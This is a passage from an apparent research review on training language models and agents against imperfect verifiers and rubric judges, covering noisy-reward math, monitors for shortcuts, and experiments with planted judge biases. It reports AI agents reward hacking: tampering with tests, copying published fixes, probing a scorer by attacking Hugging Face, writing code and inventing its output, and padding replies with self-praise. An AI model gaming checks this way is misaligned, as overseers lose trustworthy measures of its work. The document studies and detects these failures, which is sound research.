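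*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 rollouts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned a perfect reward on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated customer. An automatic checker, AgentPex, found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them, or 83%. The rules included asking for confirmation, checking the result of an action, and using a required tool for calculations. The sample is small, the model dates from 2024, and AgentPex can make mistakes. But a reward based only on the result would reinforce all 58 rollouts equally.

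*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and gives more examples. An agent can leave the database correct while telling the customer something false. It can take twenty turns over a job that needs three, or demand more proof of identity from some groups of customers than from others. No single rollout would show that last fault, because it is a difference between rollouts.

### Penalizing shortcuts

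A coding agent can also pass its tests by cheating, for example by finding a published copy of the fix or interfering with the tests. The Qwen Team regards this as a kind of false acceptance in which the agent exploits a weakness. Before training, the team removed the obvious opportunities, for example by deleting later versions of the code and cutting off internet access where a task didn't need it, but agents still found others. Only 4.3% of rollouts retrieved a copy of the solution, but 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all rollouts. Rollouts that tampered with the tests or the grading passed less often than average. These are only correlations, and agents may tamper mostly on tasks they can't solve.

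The team then added a monitor to training. It records every command, file access and network request in a rollout and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model checks a sample of new rollouts for shortcuts not yet on the list. The list has to grow because the policy may find new shortcuts once the old ones are penalized.

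The team tested two models, one trained with the monitor and one without, on three versions of SWE-bench. The figures are averages over the three versions. A pass is "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes (the sum) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The bottom row follows from the definitions, since every pass is either hacked or clean. On the tests alone, the monitored model scores nearly eight points lower than the unmonitored one. Late in the unmonitored run, the clean rate fell sharply while the pass rate on the tests could still be high, which is the typical sign of reward hacking.

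The result depends heavily on which passes count as "clean", and the same monitor that penalized shortcuts in training made that decision. If the policy learned a shortcut that isn't on the list, it appears in the table as an honest success. A better test would have been to have engineers who hadn't worked on the monitor read a sample of the clean passes.

The monitor can also make the unmonitored model look less skilled than it is, because an agent that looks up a solution might have solved the task without it. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. So the rise from 40% to 61% probably includes some tasks that the unmonitored model could have solved honestly. The rise is still strong evidence that the monitor changed the model's behaviour.

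Agents can also try to learn how the scorer works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal the answers.

### One mark for sixty turns

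A model solving a maths problem gets a mark after a few pages of working, but an agent works for much longer before it gets one. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large language model, read and wrote a total of about 3.15 million tokens in an average attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem. At that rate, one training step with 512 rollouts, as in R1-Zero's training, would use about 1.6 billion tokens to produce 512 pass-or-fail marks. Many of those marks would be useless. When Yao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, they had to discard 34.3% of the groups of attempts because every attempt in the group got the same result.

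The marks that remain are hard to interpret. Rollouts in that training averaged about 60 turns, so credit assignment is even harder than in Ruth's ten-turn conversation. An agent that reproduces the fault and finds the right file but runs out of time gets a zero, the same as an agent that browses unrelated files throughout. Early mistakes do particular damage because they affect everything that follows. Yao and colleagues noticed that agents often recover from opening the wrong file but rarely give up a wrong theory about what caused the fault.

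One solution is to split the job into steps and test each one. Zeng and colleagues built 69 programming tasks, with 5 to 15 steps per task and a verifier for each step. Each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, including any errors. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts, and for 38 of the tasks, no model ever completed every step. A model can fail this often even if it passes most steps. For example, with an 81% chance at each of eight independent steps, it would complete all eight about 18.5% of the time. Training on the final result alone would ignore most of that partial success, while scoring each step would use it. But Zeng and colleagues could write those tests because their projects have natural milestones, such as successive releases, and nobody has defined the milestones for finding an unfamiliar fault.

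### Scoring turns without an answer key

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, try to score single turns with no answer key or milestones. Their agents answer factual questions by searching for information over several turns. For each question, the method collects several rollouts and groups their final answers by meaning, so that "NYC" and "New York City" would count as one answer. Each group gets a weight, which is larger if more rollouts reached that answer and if the passages they found support it. A turn then earns credit for making the rollout's own final answer more likely:

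reward for turn t = weight × (log p_t − log p_(t−1))

Here p_t is the model's probability for that answer after turn t. Suppose the answer's weight is 0.6. A search that raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.6 × log 4, or about +0.83. A later search that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3 gets about −0.17. The final turn also gets a reward equal to the answer's weight, and earlier turns get a discounted share of later rewards.

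A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way gave exactly the right answer 36.0% of the time, averaged over seven sets of questions. The best competing method that didn't use correct answers reached 35.3%, and GRPO, using the correct answers, reached 37.1%. When Hu and colleagues added up the turn rewards and spread the total over the whole rollout, the result fell to 35.1%. This suggests that crediting individual turns helps, but differences of about one point could be due to chance in a single training run.

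The more basic problem is that the method rewards agreement, so if most rollouts make the same mistake, each turn that leads towards it can earn credit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and use the weight for supporting passages to counter it, but that would fail too if the passages were misleading. The method also needs answers that fall into groups, as short facts do, whereas eight versions of Ruth's email would probably each form a separate group.

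### Predicting the result early

Yao and colleagues address the cost problem by stopping rollouts early. They first collect complete rollouts and test results for each task. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares the successes with the failures and writes a weighted list of signs that an attempt is going well, such as reproducing the fault before editing anything. During training, each attempt stops after 40 turns, and a judge scores it against the list instead of running the tests. If the judge can't tell the attempts in a group apart, the system discards the group, which happened 9.9% of the time.

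Qwen 3.5 9B was trained on three splits of SWE-bench Verified and tested each time on the problems left out. On average it solved 44.5% before training, 49.7% after training on complete rollouts, and 51.6% after training on the early scores. For the same number of training steps, training on the early scores used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on complete rollouts. Running complete rollouts but updating the model only on the first 40 turns gave 49.8%, so the gain doesn't come simply from ignoring the later turns.

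The token saving doesn't count the complete rollouts used to write the lists. The margins of error account for chance in testing but not in training, so a lead of 1.9 points is weak evidence that early scores are better. There is stronger evidence that they did about as well with less than half the tokens once the lists were written.

The early scores managed this despite being poor predictions. When one attempt at a task later passed and another failed, the scores put them in the right order only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible explanation is that the judge can still rank attempts that are all going to fail, while the tests can't. Another is that the tests are wrong in some of the cases where they disagree with the judge. Yao and colleagues can't easily tell, because they both wrote the lists and measured the final results using SWE-bench Verified's tests,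 in which OpenAI found many faults.

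## How wrong can a verifier be before training on it fails?

Yao and colleagues' early scores for coding agents were often wrong, but training on them still worked. A verifier can make many mistakes without ruining training if the mistakes are unrelated to how a reply is written. If the policy can learn to trigger the mistakes, even a verifier that looks much more accurate can seriously harm training.

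### Random errors

Suppose a fraction p of the policy's replies are good. The verifier accepts a good reply with probability T and a bad one with probability F, and nothing else about the reply matters. Good replies contribute pT to the average score and bad ones contribute (1 − p)F, so

expected score = pT + (1 − p)F = F + (T − F)p

Suppose a verifier accepts a good reply with probability T = 0.8 and a bad one with probability F = 0.1. The expected score is then 0.31 when 30% of replies are good and 0.38 when 40% are. A perfect verifier would have raised the score by 0.10 instead of 0.07. The smaller increase still rewards improvement, because the policy can only raise its expected score by giving more good replies. If T equals F, the expected score is the same however many replies are good, and if F is larger than T, training makes the policy worse.

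Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. In their simplified model, good replies take over if T − F is positive and die out if it is negative. The size of T − F mostly affects how fast this happens. At T − F = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, it improved when T − F was positive and got worse when it was negative.

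False rejections slow training most near the end. If the verifier never rejects a good reply, the model's remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If it sometimes does, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so ten times as much training leaves a tenth of the error instead of a hundredth.

Real training runs end before a policy slowed by verifier errors catches up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at T − F = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. A penalty on drift from the starting model can make this shortfall permanent, because errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the policy settles closer to the starting model.

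### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to undo the distortion when T and F are known. One, *backward correction*, subtracts F from each mark and divides the result by T − F. With T = 0.8 and F = 0.1, an accepted reply scores 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one scores −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The scores average 1 for good replies and 0 for bad ones, as a perfect verifier's marks would. But if T − F is small, the division produces very large scores and erratic updates.

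The *forward correction* needs only the false-rejection rate, here 0.2. An accepted reply gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for good replies and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for bad ones. On average, the update pushes the policy away from bad replies and neither toward nor away from good ones.

Neither correction would have any effect in GRPO's usual formula. Both only shift and scale the two possible marks, and GRPO cancels any shift or scaling when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that step, but this makes their comparison harder to interpret because the corrected runs differ from the uncorrected ones in more than the correction. For example, the forward version also learns from groups in which every attempt got the same mark, which the usual formula ignores.

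They trained four models on maths problems and tested them on six other sets. When they flipped marks at random, with the T and F above, both corrections performed almost as well as training without errors. They also tried a real rule-based checker, which mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar notation. A small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected answers to give a running estimate of the false-rejection rate. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

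| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule alone | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language model as judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rule plus second opinion | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rule, second opinion and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the rule alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The judge did worse than the rule on every model, and left Llama's score lower than where it started.

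In another experiment, the checker's errors depended on the format of the answer. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. The uncorrected score fell even though T was at least 0.55 in every format, well above F at 0.20, so a positive T − F doesn't guarantee improvement in a real training run.

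*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such corrections assume independent errors at known rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, that study found that the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys even when given the true error rate.

### How much error models tolerate in practice

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python exercises. They picked groups of attempts at random, with a set probability, and flipped every test result in those groups. Flipping a group reverses the sign of each advantage in it, so if 30% of groups are flipped, the average update keeps 70% − 30% = 40% of its strength.

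The model's average score without flips was 0.890. The score fell by less than one point with up to 20% of groups flipped, by about two points at 30%, and sharply at 40% and above. Plesner and colleagues decline to call any of these percentages a general threshold. The test had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The pattern of errors also mattered. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 when individual attempts were flipped and 0.891 when whole groups were flipped, compared with 0.900 without flips. Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with language models that predicted their results. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 0.871, and the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 0.704, with one training run each.

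Wrong answer keys are a different kind of error because the verifier repeats the same mistake every time the problem comes up. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Performance stayed close to normal in most of the seven combinations of model and subject with up to 30% of answers wrong. Qwen models tolerated 70% in maths and science, but got worse at 50% on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive* argues that some earlier results looked robust because many of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi report its average losses as 1.5 points with 10% of answers wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

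*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers that the policy sometimes gives from those it never gives. A wrong reference answer can reinforce a mistake only if the policy already makes it. Otherwise, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

The closest thing to an accuracy threshold comes from VerifyBench, a test of judges that Gupta and Joshi cite. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures can't apply everywhere, because accuracy depends on the share of replies that are good. If 95% of replies are bad, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but the policy learns nothing from it. A verifier that accepts 90% of the good replies and 40% of the bad ones (T = 0.9, F = 0.4) is only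 about 62% accurate on the same replies, but if its errors are random, training on it still pushes the policy toward good replies on average.

A model can improve even when its rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a standard maths test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the limit on step size amplifies habits the model already had. Another is that the model had memorized the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Success with a noisy verifier is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is adequate if the only model tested is Qwen2.5-Math, which supplies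 two of the four columns in the table above.

### Errors that the policy can learn

Now suppose the verifier always accepts bad replies that have a certain feature, perhaps a particular opening phrase. At the start of training, 30% of replies are good, and the verifier accepts 80% of them. Another 69% are bad and lack the feature, and it accepts 10% of those. The last 1% are bad and have the feature, so it accepts them all.

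Multiplying each share by e^(s × acceptance rate), then rescaling the shares to add up to 100%, imitates training. Here, s measures how hard training optimizes the score. Rad and colleagues show that this rule gives the best trade-off between a high score and staying close to the starting policy when the penalty on distance has weight 1/s.

| s | Good | Plainly bad | Exploiting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
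| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 74% | 21% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 6.1 | 87% | 3% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80% | under 1% | 20% | 0.84 |
| 17 | 50% | under 1% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 7% | under 1% | 93% | 0.99 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but the share of good replies peaks at s = 6.1 and then falls.

The good share peaks exactly where the formula for random errors predicts. It grows only while the verifier accepts good replies more often than the average reply, so it stops growing when the average score reaches 0.80. By then, most of the remaining bad replies are exploiting ones, and F has risen from 11% to 80%, the same as T. Training still fails when F overtakes T, but here F rises because the policy's bad replies shift toward exploiting ones during training. An audit before training would have found T = 80% and F = 11%, and the verifier would have looked safe.

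Making the exploit rarer at the start delays the point where it catches up with good replies, but by proportionally much less. Good and exploiting replies are equally common when 0.3 × e^(0.8s) = 0.01 × e^s, which gives s = 5 × ln 30, or about 17. If the exploit started out a hundred times rarer, that value would rise only to about 40.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. It assumes that the acceptance rates never change, that the policy can shift freely between the three kinds of reply, that exploiting replies are always bad, and that the exploit is present from the start. In a real run, a policy may never find a rare exploit, or it may find several new ones.

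Researchers first studied this pattern in reward models fitted to human preferences. Gupta and Joshi credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023) with showing that a policy eventually over-optimizes a learned proxy. Pass-or-fail verifiers seemed safer, and much of the early work on their errors assumed the errors were random.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested that assumption by adding deliberate faults to a perfect verifier. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals. With the perfect verifier, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. The faults had very different effects:

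- When the verifier accepted any reply containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed to almost zero. The model wrote Python code and then made up its output.
- When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy stalled below the normal level, at 64% by Gupta and Joshi's account. The model began with the word and still did most of the arithmetic properly.
- When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, accuracy also stalled. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer.
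- When it rejected every correct answer written in English, training was only slower. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

The last verifier began with a false-rejection rate close to 100%, yet it did less harm than the others. A policy that learns to avoid false rejections must still answer correctly to earn the reward, whereas false acceptances let it earn the reward with wrong answers. The effect of the trigger phrases depended on how often they appeared before training and whether replies containing them tended to be correct. The overall error rate was a poor predictor of harm. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the truth, the results got worse.

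Gupta and Joshi collect similar cases with faults that nobody planted. One judge readily rewarded phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Programs can fail as verifiers too, and the score from one logic checker diverged from true performance after about 250 steps. But weak tests for short Python exercises raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, apparently because the policy never learned to target the gaps in the tests.

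F can also rise because bad replies become more convincing. In one study that involved no training, a verifier with no answer key accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one.

### Stopping early and staying close

Stopping at s = 6.1 in the example would give 87% good replies. The verifier's score keeps rising past that point, so the trainer needs a gold measure to decide when to stop. If experts marked 400 replies at each check, they could estimate the share of good replies to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall from 87% to 80%. Even at the best stopping point, replies that exploit the verifier are ten times as common as they were at the start.

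A penalty on distance from the starting model has much the same effect. In the example, a weight of 1/6.1, or 0.16, keeps the policy at the peak, while a weight of 0.06 lets the share of good replies fall to 50%. Choosing the weight requires the same gold measure, and a heavy penalty also limits real improvement. Updating the reference copy during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, weakens the protection. Three rounds at s = 6, each starting from the previous round's model, have the same effect as one round at s = 18, which leaves only 45% of replies good.

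### Combining verifiers

Suppose a reply must pass two verifiers, each with the acceptance rates above for good and plainly bad replies, and that their errors on those replies are independent. Together they accept 64% of good replies and 1% of plainly bad ones. If the second verifier accepts only 10% of exploiting replies, the pair also accepts only 10%, and good replies earn more reward on average however hard the trainer optimizes. Using two verifiers doubles the checking and raises the false-rejection rate from 20% to 36%.

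If both verifiers have the same weakness, using the pair is worse than using one alone. Replies that exploit the weakness still pass every time, but good replies pass less often, so the share of good replies peaks at 77% instead of 87%.

Language models often share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones. Gupta and Joshi also describe a method of combining judges that accounts for shared errors and usually beats a simple majority vote, but nobody has tested it in training.

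A second verifier can instead overrule false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from having a small model recheck answers that a rule rejected, which added 6% to the time per step. In Cai and colleagues' table, using a second verifier without the correction did worse than the rule alone on three of four models, possibly because the second verifier also accepts some wrong answers.

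### Updating the verifier during training

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy gets stronger, so trainers have to keep improving the verifier alongside the policy. In the example, if someone finds the exploit at s = 6.1 and cuts its acceptance rate to 10%, a further round of training at s = 6 brings the share of good replies above 99%. The Qwen Team applies this idea in its monitor for coding agents, which has a growing list of shortcuts.

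In the best direct test in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers took the judge that rewarded empty replies, searched for short strings that fooled it, and retrained it to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two sets of problems. But a fresh search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time, so the searching and retraining would have to continue.

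Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier for some of the steps. Using it for one step in ten rescued most of the stalled runs, but preventing collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct work. If the perfect verifier were a human expert, checking one step in ten of a run like R1-Zero's would require about 530,000 judgments.

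An update can also introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of programming tasks in which language models wrote new tests to close loopholes, and 62% of those tests were defective because they rejected the reference solution. After each update, the trainer has to measure both T and F again on the current policy's replies.

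## Can a written rubric graded by a model replace a verifier?

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that replaces an answer key when a reply has no single correct form. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria the reply meets. When Ruth pastes in her contract and asks what it means for her, an employment lawyer could list what a good reply should mention. The judge then answers narrow questions, such as whether the reply gives the size of the repayment, instead of rating the reply as a whole.

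Models trained with model-graded rubrics improve at first. With more training, they also learn to meet the criteria in ways that make their replies longer and less accurate.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels determine the weights. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion and a formula adds up the marks. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark.

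Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of the explicit formula, which also covers criteria that describe faults:

reward = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge finds the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights. The second covers faults, which have negative weights and add to the score when absent. The result is always between 0 and 1.

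Suppose a rubric for Ruth's contract question has five criteria, and the judge marks two replies correctly.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she must repay £3,000 if she leaves within two years | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when the two years begin | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking the company to reduce the repayment | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests showing the clause to a lawyer | 2 | No | Yes |
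| Misstates the contract | −3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 11/15 = 0.73 | 12/15 = 0.80 |

The short reply earns 5 + 3 points for content and 3 for avoiding the false statement, for a total of 11. The long reply earns all 12 points for content and loses only the 3 for accuracy, so GRPO would reinforce it over the short one despite its false statement. If the judge missed the error, the long reply would score a perfect 1. Doubling the penalty to −6 puts the short reply ahead, at 14/18 (0.78) against 12/18 (0.67), but only if the judge catches the error.

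The best version of *Rubrics as Rewards* achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on a judge's direct overall score. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent because the benchmark uses hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, comes with rubrics written by physicians, so a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics in general has an advantage there.

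The method spread quickly. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the companies only partly document the practice.

### Credit for criteria the reply doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, distinguish two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. The judge can give credit for a criterion the reply doesn't meet, or it can apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important.

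To study the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge on each of two sets of prompts, medical and science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies against the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. The panel gave a reply credit for a criterion only if all three models agreed.

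On replies from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each field. The weak judge's errors were mostly false acceptances, which made up 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose throughout training. On medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, and the HealthBench score reached 0.316 by the end.

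Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Part of the rise could happen without exploitation, because a noisy judge sometimes changes its verdict by chance, and these changes make up more of the new credits once a policy stops improving. But the fall on HealthBench suggests that the replies did get worse.

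The 53,447 false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted one of them. An example would be giving a reply to Ruth full credit for mentioning the £3,000 but not the two years. In the second, the judge inferred a statement that the reply never made. In the third, it accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

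The two judges look much closer when measured against experts' marks. In medicine, the strong judge had a macro-F1 score (which averages accuracy on passes and failures) of 80.2 out of 100, about the same as the panel members, and the weak judge scored 76.3. That test used replies from older models that had not trained against either judge. The four-point gap gave little indication of how differently the two training runs would turn out.

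Calling three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop. They show the policy the rubric, let it write replies, and then compute how probable the same policy finds each word with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of [log p(word | question) − log p(word | question and rubric)]

The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the step with the best gap was within 100 steps of the one with the best panel score. The weak judge's own score did not show when the panel's score had peaked. However, the method treats the rubric as the ideal, so it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

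### Planting a bias in the judge

Some of a judge's errors come from consistent biases. Researchers have found that language models acting as judges favour long replies, flattery, certain formats, replies that include assurances of their own quality, and text they wrote themselves. The order of two replies can affect how a judge compares them, so Mahmoud and colleagues had theirs score each pair in both orders. Judges are also less consistent across languages. In an ordinary training run, several of these biases act at once and nobody can observe the true quality of a reply, so it is hard to tell which bias the policy has learned to exploit.

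Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

In these terms, reward hacking means that average bias rises while average true quality stays level or falls. A policy cannot learn to exploit the noise because, like the random verifier errors discussed earlier, it does not consistently favor any behavior.

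To make the bias visible, the researchers added a known bias to the reward. An ordinary judge scores the reply against the rubric. A second judge adds 0.5 if the reply contains a particular feature, such as a certain word, a phrase of blessing, praise for the reply itself or a particular layout. Training uses only the total, but the researchers record both parts. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instructions with constraints) and HealthBench, with one planted bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the total kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The model did not learn to exploit the other two biases, blessings on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced those features by itself.

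Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first step at which the two scores have clearly separated and the feature is common among the top-scoring replies. That step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 pairs and used the step that came up most often. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and compares the odds of finding the feature in good replies with the odds in bad ones.

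| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds of self-praise appearing in good replies were about half those in bad ones, and the policy took the longest to exploit it. This may be because training on quality discouraged self-praise while the planted bonus rewarded it. Features that were about equally common in good and bad replies had no such opposing pressure. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how often each feature appeared at the start, which *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found to matter for planted trigger phrases. But the pattern suggests that the most urgent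 biases to look for are those favoring features that accompany good work, such as a tidy layout or a reassuring tone.

Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, with the feature appearing in at least 40% more of the replies within 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B managed to use only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

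The damage also appeared on IFBench, a separate test of unfamiliar constraints. The model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training with the ordinary judge, and 23.7 after training with the judge biased toward self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of replies, the self-praising model scored 10.5, up slightly from 10.3 before training. A model judge used for the final test can share the bias that spoiled the training.

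Wang and colleagues then built an agent that searches training logs for the step where hacking began. It is given the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the two parts of the score. The agent compares early replies with late ones, proposes which shortcut the policy is using, writes code to count it at different steps, and narrows down when it began. In the six hacked runs, the best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the layout run, where hacking began gradually. General coding agents given the same logs missed by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that read the logs one step at a time detected no hacking in three of the six runs.

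This comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A single planted bias is also easier to find than the mix of biases in a real judge, and the "ordinary" judge that stands in for true quality is biased too. The detector's advantage is that it needs only a reader who compares the policy's replies over time, not a trusted measure of quality.

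### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse reply. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained under the strong judge. They had the same three-model panel compare its replies to 500 prompts with those of the model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. A lenient training judge can't explain the contrast, because both figures come from the panel.

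On 432 of the prompts, both methods produced a winner by majority vote. On 304 of those (70%), the trained model beat the untrained one under the rubric but lost to it in the panel's free judgment. Without the rubric, the judges also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
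| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric had instructions to score conciseness and to mark a long reply with several errors below a short, accurate one. The 78.4% is partly a result of those instructions. A patient who wanted every possibility covered might have chosen differently, and no doctors compared the replies. But the instructions are a reasonable account of what people want from medical advice, and factual correctness fell as well as conciseness.

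The contrast was smaller on HealthBench prompts. Where both methods produced a majority winner, the rubric favoured the trained model on 68% of prompts, while the free judgment favoured the untrained one on 57%. The HealthBench gains reported earlier therefore show that a model meets more of the physicians' criteria, but not necessarily that a careful reader would prefer its replies.

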